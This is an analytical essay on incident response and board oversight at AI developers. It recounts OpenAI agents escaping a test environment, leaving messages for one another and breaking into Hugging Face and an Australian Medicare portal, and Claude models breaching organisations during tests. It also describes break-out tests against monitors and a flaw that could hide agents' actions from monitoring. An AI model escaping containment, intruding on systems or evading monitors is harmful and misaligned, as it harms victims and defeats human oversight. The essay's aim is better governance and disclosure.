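| Contain | The responder on call, acting alone | Nobody has to approve a shutdown |
| Preserve evidence | Security staff and company lawyers | They copy records before engineers rebuild anything |
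| Notify victims and authorities | A named officer outside the research division | A fixed deadline that only an independent director can extend |
| Publish | A committee of outside directors | The committee sets the scope of any outside review |
| Restart | The safety officer and the same committee | They write the restart test before anyone runs it |

The officer who approved the system, or dismissed an alarm about it, should help establish the facts but should not decide alone whether to disclose them. Some important fact is always missing in the first days of an incident, and an officer who fears embarrassment can delay disclosure to wait for it, sincerely believing that she is being prudent.

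Delay is sometimes justified, because an early account may be wrong and describing a flaw before anyone has repaired it helps other attackers. These are mostly reasons to postpone publication, and they seldom justify withholding a warning from the victim, who can change passwords and save records while the developer investigates. A deadline makes early notice the default. For example, the developer could be required to warn the victim after 72 hours unless an independent director agrees in writing to hold the warning back.

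### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran the test with some safeguards switched off, in an environment designed to keep the models off the internet. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. They got out of this environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for the test's answers. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

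| Date (2026) | Decision or event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | Responders trace an alert to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders open a security incident, take the affected server offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
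| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | After a new alert, OpenAI stops the ExploitGym runs and connects its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model responsible |
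| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

Responders had a good chance to prevent the attack on June 27. By then they had found that agents were using a server as an improvised message board and as a route through the network. Suppose that stopping the run would have cost $20,000 in lost work. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing cost of the later investigation at $4 million to $15 million. Even on the lower figure, and without counting the harm to Hugging Face, stopping the run was worthwhile if the chance of such an attack exceeded 0.5 per cent ($20,000 ÷ $4 million). An engineer who sees many false alarms might reasonably have put the chance lower, which is a reason to make stopping the default rather than leave it to one person's estimate during a shift.

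According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the response on July 5 did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered, although other staff had seen it in May and June. They repaired the flaws they had found, and the tests resumed two days later. The agents were back on the internet by July 8. Before anyone approves a restart, responders should have to search earlier alerts on the same system and ask the teams that use it what they have seen.

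Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. In its August report, it promised to "clarify decision rights" over pausing work, isolating systems, notifying affected parties and approving a return to normal. So five weeks after the attack came to light, OpenAI was still working out who held most of the powers in the first table.

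Someone also needs to check that an order to stop a system has been carried out. OpenAI's teams reported by July 23 that they had shut down all work with the family of models involved, but on July 29 the company found another version and shut that down too. OpenAI has since said it is building tools that would let responders halt every test of a given kind at once and would end a test automatically if nobody answered an alarm.

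OpenAI disclosed its involvement within about a day of discovering it. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the discovery came when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because an attacker had used them. OpenAI therefore got the fact it was missing by contacting the victim while it had only partial information.

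The speed of that disclosure is weak evidence of how OpenAI behaves when it could keep quiet. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might soon have identified OpenAI without help.

OpenAI was slower to explain what had happened. Its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on July 23, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The company said that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing a review and that a technical report would follow. Fortune (2026) quoted Hugging Face's technical account on July 29, four weeks before OpenAI's appeared.

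OpenAI also brought in two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which published a 91-page analysis on August 26. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. This excluded the decision not to stop the run on June 27 and the response on July 5, so they could study how the agents behaved during the attack but not the human decisions that had allowed it. If a committee of outside directors had set the scope, it could have extended the review back to May.

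### The Medicare portal

A less visible case tested whether OpenAI would tell a victim that had not noticed the breach. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent reached non-public statistics and internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of the dates below from documents that the Australian government released on November 23.

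| Date (2026) | Decision or event |
|---|---|
| June 18 | The agent breaks into the portal (early on June 19 in Australia) |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past tests and training |
| Early September | Sam Altman meets Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and does not mention it |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public |
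| September 11 | The agency's security staff find the email |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| September 19 | The responsible minister's staff tell the prime minister's office |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |
| October 6 | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologises to a parliamentary inquiry |

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because "we wanted to understand more of the facts", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He admitted that the company should have told the people affected much sooner, and said it had learned to give notice even when it has only partial information.

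On July 6, one day after finding the break-in, OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw in JFrog's server software, which OpenAI's agents had attacked. It could have sent Services Australia a similar warning in August, adding that it was still checking whether the agent had seen personal data. Companies need a deadline for reporting break-ins by their own agents because these are harder to report than flaws in someone else's product.

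LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports Kwon's statement that Altman did not know about the breach when he met Marles, although others in the company did. Kwon also admitted that the way people inside OpenAI learned of it "could have been much better". If Kwon's account is right, Altman did not hide the breach from Marles, but a report about a foreign government's computers had gone at least two weeks without reaching the chief executive. The decision to wait seems to have been made lower down, though Kwon attributed it only to "we".

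OpenAI's choice of a public inbox caused a delay of almost 36 hours. The Australian government was responsible for part of the later delay. The agency took four days to confirm the flaw and rated the incident "low" in impact, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it for another four days. A developer that breaks into a government system should telephone the national cybersecurity authority as well as write to the agency.

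Victims can also have reasons to prefer silence. On September 18 Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. The portal had been offline for three days by then, so secrecy was no longer needed to protect it. A victim should be able to ask for a short delay while it makes repairs, but should not be able to block publication.

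In the same documents, a minister's employee cited news reports that OpenAI had set itself a deadline of six business days to publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" and 12 for those that needed a minor investigation. Since OpenAI judges when an incident is ready, it also decides when the six days begin.

### What the Australian inquiry recommended

At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not emailed. This creates a difficulty for lawmakers, because a company that expects a penalty for reporting a breach nobody else has noticed may stop looking for breaches.

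According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the 46 recommendations in the inquiry's final report include clear deadlines for reporting incidents and evaluators placed inside the companies. They would also stop regulators from penalising a company on the basis of certain information it was obliged to report, though regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties on the evidence they found. This is sensible if the protection covers only prompt reports. Otherwise a company could delay reporting a breach for months and still be protected.

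The government announced on November 10 that it would require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents promptly, under the supervision of a new regulator. Neither the announcement nor the report changes the law. In the meantime, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and says it will "err on the side of notification", according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*.

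### Anthropic's disclosure of July 30

Anthropic had incidents of its own. On July 30, 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The timeline of known decisions is short:

- April: the earliest of the tests takes place.
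- July 16–21: Hugging Face announces its attack, and OpenAI accepts responsibility.
- July 30: Anthropic discloses the three breaches.
- October 6: Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, tells the Australian inquiry that a "lengthy, deep investigation" since the Hugging Face attack has found no breaches of Australian government systems.

The most important date is when someone at Anthropic first recognised a breach. If the review that followed the Hugging Face attack uncovered all three breaches, Anthropic told the public about two weeks after starting the review, much faster than OpenAI did over Medicare. If a member of staff had understood in April what was happening, the same disclosure was three months late. A developer should therefore publish the date it first recognised a breach, along with the dates of the breach and the disclosure.

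Both companies found old breaches by searching their records after another breach had become public. Since those records already existed, this is some evidence that neither company had been looking hard enough before.

### The reporting deadlines

LBC reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged at the Australian hearing that notifying the authorities had been at their discretion. Three sets of rules elsewhere impose notification deadlines on developers of the most capable models.

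Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law's narrow definition covers death or injury caused by a loss of control or by unauthorised access to a model's weights, and harm from a catastrophe. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

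New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and allows 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature amended it to follow California's law closely, so it will probably cover much the same incidents.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. The time allowed for a first report depends on the harm:

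- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The table applies these rules to the Medicare breach, counting from August 12, the latest date on which OpenAI can have discovered it.

| Rule | In force in August 2026? | Would it have applied? | Deadline if it had | OpenAI's email of September 10 |
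|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Probably not, since nobody was hurt and the agent evaded the portal's controls, not OpenAI's | August 27 | 14 days late |
| RAISE Act | No | Probably not, for the same reason | August 15 | 26 days late |
| EU Code | Yes, for its signatories | Doubtful, since the model was unreleased and the victim was outside the EU | August 17, as a cybersecurity breach | 24 days late |

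The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* raises the same doubt about whether Europe's rules cover the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. Under SB 53, the Hugging Face case is more borderline than the Medicare case. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but a lawyer could dispute whether they deceived the company or only exploited its software. If the incident qualified, the 15-day deadline would depend on the date of discovery. Counting from July 20 gives August 4, while counting from June 27, when responders first saw what the agents were doing, gives July 12, in the middle of the attack.

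All three deadlines start to run only when the developer knows about the incident. None would have been running during the 55 days between the break-in on June 18 and August 12, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time. A deadline therefore needs to come with a duty to keep records of what agents do and to search those records regularly. The deadline should also start to run when anyone on the security staff has good reason to suspect a breach, because otherwise a company could delay the start by not telling senior officers.

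These reports go to public authorities, and none of the three rules requires the developer to tell the victim. OpenAI could have met every deadline in the table and still left Services Australia with an open flaw. Australia's new law, or a developer's own policy, should set a separate and shorter deadline for warning the victim.

### Pausing and restarting training

Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28 while OpenAI tested the safeguards on smaller runs, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

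OpenAI gave two accounts of its reasons. Fortune reports that the company told journalists on August 18 that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. Eight days later, OpenAI wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards in response to that incident and, separately, to the abilities of its Astra model. The reason for a pause affects when it should end. If OpenAI stopped because of an escape, it should restart once it has closed the escape route and checked for others, but that repair is not enough if it stopped because a new model was unusually dangerous.

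OpenAI set the condition for restarting and also judged whether it had met that condition. In August the condition was "more evidence of alignment", with no required score and no named person or group to judge it, so an outsider could not have said on August 27 whether the company was ready to restart.

On September 20, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused work on its most capable models until October 1. During those 11 days, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environment. They succeeded in several ways, some of them using previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI made repairs. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that agents had no route to the internet they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from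 our monitors". The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* explains that OpenAI also decided to train these models with stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access.

An attempted break-out is a good restart test because another team can repeat it. But the word "trivially" does not rule out an escape route that takes effort, and the agents in July had been very persistent. OpenAI also chose the attackers and decided which findings it had to fix before restarting.

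The public learned of the restart on October 23, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

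OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group and its Safety and Security Committee were involved in reviewing its work after the Hugging Face attack. Being involved in a review is weaker than having the power to approve the restart. The committee could have set the test on September 21, asked METR or Redwood to check the repairs, and recorded who judged the result. An 11-day pause would have been long enough to set the test and record who judged the result, though the outside check might have extended the pause.

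### David Robinson's criticism

On October 3, 2026, the *Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson, who had just resigned as OpenAI's safety transparency lead. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 major model releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. Robinson argued that OpenAI releases systems, finds problems and then strengthens its safeguards, an approach the company calls iterative deployment. In his view, this makes periodic failures inevitable, and they get worse as the models become more capable.

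A former OpenAI safety employee wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers assume that any machine or person can fail and build in several layers of protection. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* (2026) says that he cited a recent case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. If so, giving a responder the authority to shut a system down was not enough, and the company should also have tested the switch regularly. Tom's Hardware adds that the older industries learned many of their rules from fatal accidents. They too learned partly by trial and error, but AI companies can adopt their rules without repeating the accidents.

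OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. He said it was also improving its monitoring and working more with outside evaluators. The record supports the claim about pausing, but OpenAI imposed its July and September pauses after models had escaped, which is the pattern Robinson described. Its restrictions on Astra in August are better evidence in its favor, because it acted on test results before that model had harmed anyone.

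Robinson thought the problem was more one of culture than of rules, and that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. Three days after the essay appeared, Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had been trying to devise its own standard for notifying victims while the breaches were coming to light. He said the law should set that standard, "so we are not making all these decisions".

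## Checking the officers through boards, trusts and outside reviewers

Jason Kwon wanted the law to take some decisions out of OpenAI's hands. For now, the people best placed to overrule a chief executive on a release are directors, trustees and reviewers, and they work mostly under rules that the developers wrote. Some of them have considerable power on paper. Four questions help to show whether they can use it:

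1. Does the overseer learn of a decision in time to change it?
2. Can it act without the executive's consent?
3. Who appoints it, and who pays it?
4. Has it ever said no?

An overseer can do well on some of these tests and still be ineffective. A committee with the power to halt any release can do little if it learns of releases only after they are public. A committee that hears early may avoid asking questions if its members owe their seats to the chief executive. The last test needs the most care, because a strong committee may have no refusals on record if executives have stopped proposing what they know it will reject. Still, one refusal is evidence that the members are willing to oppose management, which no charter can guarantee.

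### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on May 28, 2024. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). It was led by four directors, including Altman, the chief executive. The other five original members were senior staff, including Aleksander Madry, then head of preparedness. Altman and the staff members were well placed to hear of every release in time, but they held six of the nine seats, so the board was taking advice on Altman's decisions from a committee on which he and his staff had the majority.

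Altman left the committee that September, after its 90-day review of OpenAI's safety practices. The committee then consisted of four directors, led by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI gave the committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024).

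A board can usually take back what it gives to a committee, but OpenAI's next reorganisation made that harder. In 2025 the company wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing the plan because a charity controlled the business. California agreed not to object, on terms set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

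- The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- A contract between the foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board and not on the company's. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives whatever its directors receive about safety.
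- On safety and security questions, the company's directors and the committee may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.

The power to halt a model that is within the thresholds matters because the thresholds cover only biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A chatbot that made vulnerable users more ill might not cross any of them. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that his committee's concerns included effects on mental health.

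OpenAI's directors also face an unusual limit on what they may consider. When they decide a safety question, they may not give shareholders' financial interests any weight, so they can't defend a hurried release by pointing to what a delay would have cost investors. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, must balance shareholders' interests against those of other people.

These terms, promised to the state of California, are also harder to change than the Preparedness Framework, a safety framework that Altman can rewrite unless the board intervenes. The foundation must notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, both parties must agree in writing to end the memorandum, and disputes go to the superior court in San Francisco.

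It is less clear whether every major release needs the committee's consent or the committee can only object. The contract would settle this, but OpenAI has not published it or explained which matters count as safety and security, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by staff of two advocacy groups that criticised the restructuring. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee.

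### What the committee hears, and from whom

Before a major release, the company's leaders brief the committee on the safety tests. The committee therefore gets this information in time, but largely from the people whose decision it is checking. Kolter also has the right to attend the company's board meetings, which gives him a second source, though directors depend on the same leaders for most of what they know. In 2024, OpenAI promised the committee regular contact with the safety and security teams. That could be more valuable if staff can speak to the committee without their managers present.

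Incidents are harder for the committee to oversee, since nobody has to seek its approval before something goes wrong. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the agents' earlier escapes before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI put the committee in charge of overseeing the investigation afterwards, which is useful but no substitute for early notice. It would help to require responders to notify the committee's chair the same day they find that an agent has reached the internet without permission, whether or not they think it is serious.

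The committee also needs staff to read what it receives. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. This is partly within the foundation's control, because the memorandum requires the company to supply the staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs, without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides, so if the foundation has no analysts, it has either not asked for them or not insisted.

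Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, may not see the need. During the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he was asked whether the foundation had staff for AI safety research. He called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was right that the foundation does no research, but he left out the job that California's agreement gave the foundation's committee.

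### Who sits on both boards

The foundation's board appoints and can remove the company's directors, but for most of the first year after the restructuring, the two boards had the same members apart from Kolter. Altman sat on both. A director who halted a release as a member of the SSC would have to explain the lost revenue to her colleagues on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

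The two states had tried to reduce the overlap between the boards. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the foundation had to have, within a year, at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who were not on the company's board. Instead, in July 2026, OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Not For Private Gain points out that Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

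OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the foundation's board in September 2026. Stokel-Walker reports that he attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. His appointment appears to meet Delaware's condition about a month before the deadline. California's version says "at least one current" director in addition to the chair, so a strict reader could argue that someone already on both boards had to give up the company seat. Either way, the foundation now has two directors who don't owe a separate duty to the company, so a chair who wants to stop a release has a colleague who is also free of that duty.

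### Two formal delays

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026 he testified at the Musk trial that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that management had not pushed back.

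This is the best evidence that any overseer at the two companies has used its power. The committee's chair gave it in a trial about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so he had a reason to present the committee as effective. But he was under oath, and the company's records could have contradicted him. He did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Executives may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it asked only for delays that did little harm to the company. The testimony also concerns the period before Astra, the first model for which the commercial and safety stakes were both very high.

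OpenAI could settle much of this without revealing anything sensitive. The memorandum requires the company to publish a report at least once a year on progress towards its mission, and Not For Private Gain recommends that the report cover when and how the committee required safeguards or delayed a model. The date, length and a one-line reason for each delay would be enough for an outsider to judge whether the committee objects only when it's convenient.

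### Who votes on what at Anthropic

Anthropic, whose shares began trading publicly on November 19, 2026, divides power through five classes of shares. The table combines accounts of the prospectus from NDTV Profit and thezvi.

| Class | Held by | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share on general matters, 49.9 per cent of the total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
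| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC | 50.1 per cent on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors |

According to Financial Express, each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides. Four founders who agree can therefore outvote all other shareholders on general matters, including the choice of the directors the trust does not elect.

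Accounts differ on how many seats the trust controls. Stokel-Walker reports that it can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. NDTV Profit supports that number, describing the trust's directors as a majority of the authorised seats. Thezvi, who read the filing closely, agrees that they are a majority but adds that one of their seats is "trickier". Both can be right if the trust elects four directors but is not entirely free in its choice of the fourth. The trust is therefore formally entitled to four of the seven seats.

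The difference matters most when the board is divided. With four directors of its own choosing, the trust can expect to win a vote against the three the founders elect. If it can freely choose only three, it has to persuade a fourth director. Even with four authorised seats, the trust would lose its majority while one was vacant, leaving the board split three against three.

### How the trust performs on the tests

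The trust does well on appointment and pay. When the economist Ben Bernanke joined it, Anthropic described the trustees as independent of management and investors, with no equity and no share of profits, so they don't lose money when a launch is late. But the founders helped to select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence, and he called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

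The trust is better suited to correcting a run of bad decisions than to stopping a single one, because it usually sees a Risk Report only after the officers have approved it. The exception is when the case for release rests largely on rivals' models. The trustees would then have to persuade the directors to act, or replace them with directors willing to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This could take weeks, and the model would be in use for most of that time.

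The trustees' expertise may also lie outside AI safety. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the fields that trustees should know, but thezvi concludes that the trust still looks like a good body for corporate governance rather than for AI safety. No public account describes the trust removing a director or objecting to a release. It may have agreed with management, or its members may have objected in private.

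### Overruling the trust

Anthropic's original design for its Long-Term Benefit Trust let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Such a provision makes sense because trustees who owe nothing to anybody could become eccentric or negligent, and nobody could otherwise correct them.

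The listing changed who the shareholders are. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees vote through Class E shares, and how many they hold depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. The employees with the most votes are therefore those who have pledged the most, and they may care more about the company's mission than other shareholders do. But they still work for the founders, and the value of their gifts rises and falls with the share price.

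The trustees are secure against public investors, and apparently against the founders alone. They are least secure when a popular chief executive has the support of his staff, which is also when an overseer who objects to a launch is most likely to be isolated. Anthropic could reduce this danger by making any vote to overrule the trust take effect only after 90 days and letting the trustees publish their reasons in the meantime. Founders and staff could still replace a bad trust, but they could not use the vote to push through a particular release.

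According to The Standard, the founders' power will end once most of them have left, when the Class F share disappears and directors begin serving staggered three-year terms. Thezvi expects the trust to run the company from then on.

### Anthropic's board committees

Anthropic's board committee on safety and risk is closer to the work than the trust is. In October 2026 its two members were Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, neither of whom worked for Dario Amodei. But Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Anthropic's committee appears to have nothing as definite as the written power OpenAI's committee has to halt a release.

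A board resolution could supply it, but would also have to deal with the committee's size, since two members who disagree cannot form a majority. If a split vote counted as a halt, either member could stop a launch until the full board met. Adding a third member, preferably one who has worked on testing AI models, would be better.

Nasdaq's rules normally require independent directors to handle nominations, but they exempt a "controlled company", in which one holder has enough votes to choose most of the board. The Standard explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. This exemption lets Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, sit on the nominating and corporate governance committee, even though Anthropic created the trust to make the board more independent.

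She may have little influence over the trust's seats, because the trustees elect those directors. But nominating committees commonly also recommend which directors serve on each committee. If Anthropic's does so, she has a say in who sits on the safety and risk committee, and therefore in who checks her brother. Anthropic could easily solve this by having her stand aside from those recommendations.

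### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. No overseer at an AI developer has used a stronger power, but Altman returned within days. The directors controlled a non-profit that owed investors nothing, and they had the formal power to dismiss him without anyone else's approval. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, from venture capitalists and from staff who held equity in a company worth more than $80 billion.

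Testimony at the Musk trial in 2026 showed that the directors had little support among the people they most needed. Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. According to Fortune (2026), Sutskever then signed the letter demanding Altman's return because he feared the company would otherwise be destroyed. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, also thought OpenAI might fall apart. She testified that Altman had been deceptive with her, but she wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

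The later independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, but the two are hard to separate when directors rely on the chief executive for information. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT without telling directors. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board.

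Neither witness is neutral. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, and Murati now runs a rival developer. But their accounts fit earlier reports that directors learned of the GPT-4 test in India from an employee. If those accounts are accurate, the board's first difficulty was that it could not rely on hearing about releases in time. It responded by using its most drastic power.

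Dismissal was a poor way to deal with that problem. It threatened everybody's job and shares at once, which united staff and investors against the board. An order to hold back one model for a month threatens much less. Kolter's committee has formally asked for a delay twice, by his account without resistance, whereas most members of the 2023 board lost their seats because of its one attempt at dismissal. Overseers are more likely to use a limited power, and to keep their positions after using it. This is a reason to give Anthropic's directors or trustees a direct right to suspend a release, since the trust's main power is to remove directors, which is nearly as drastic as dismissing a chief executive.

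Directors who have to dismiss someone should beforehand have a successor who has agreed to serve knowing the reasons, and a written explanation that staff and investors can read the same day. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it gave the public no examples of his lack of candour, and left its own interim chief executive asking why the board had acted.

Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and clients that what happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. That is only partly reassuring to anyone who wants an effective check. Directors elected by the trust could still vote to dismiss Dario Amodei. But Anthropic's staff would have votes to use against the trust, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten and petition, and the founders would probably side with Amodei.

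### Outside reviewers

A reviewer from another organisation has no career at the company to protect. Anthropic's reviewers must also pass a strict conflict-of-interest test, and the trust must approve the company's choice of reviewers. But they have no veto and often see the evidence late, so they depend on others to act on what they publish.

Letting the company choose the reviewer can undo much of this. Suppose that a risk report is weak, and that each of five qualified reviewers would independently have an 80 per cent chance of objecting to it. If the company picks one at random, the report has a 20 per cent chance of passing. If it can predict how each would react, that chance rises to 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵), because it needs only one of the five not to object. This can happen without dishonesty, since a manager may simply prefer the reviewer who seems most reasonable. The trust's approval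 helps only if the trustees sometimes choose a different name. It would be safer for the trustees to draw up the list and pick from it in rotation.

The scope of a review matters as much as the choice of reviewer. OpenAI, for example, asked METR and Redwood Research to review only one week of the Hugging Face affair. The contract should let the reviewer ask about earlier events it thinks are relevant, and should require the company to list in the published report any information requests it refused.

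### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI developers and called for companies and governments to coordinate the pace of development. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as confirming that the company will embed evaluators unilaterally but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

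An embedded evaluator should be able to spot problems much earlier than a visiting reviewer. She can watch a model during training, attend the meeting at which staff discuss a strange result, and ask to see the raw data before anyone has written a summary. At OpenAI in May 2026, she might have heard about the agents' message board two months before the attack. But OpenAI's own staff saw the board and did not grasp its importance, so she would also have needed to understand what she saw and to know someone with the power to stop the run.

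People who share an office also tend to become friends. After a year among engineers whom she likes, an evaluator may begin to accept their explanations too readily, and if her organisation depends on the company for access, an unwelcome report could end the arrangement. Several terms would protect her independence:

- She reports directly to the SSC at OpenAI, or to the safety and risk committee and the trust at Anthropic, without showing managers the report first.
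- She serves for a fixed period, perhaps 18 months, and then moves to another developer.
- The company can't end her access early without the committee's consent.
- She may tell the public that the company has denied her access to something, even if she can't reveal what it was.

None of these gives her a veto. If she had the right to require a short pause until the committee had heard her, the people who can act on a problem would learn of it from the person who sees it first.

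### The White House accord

The Associated Press reported that the six companies that signed the White House accord of September 29, 2026, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

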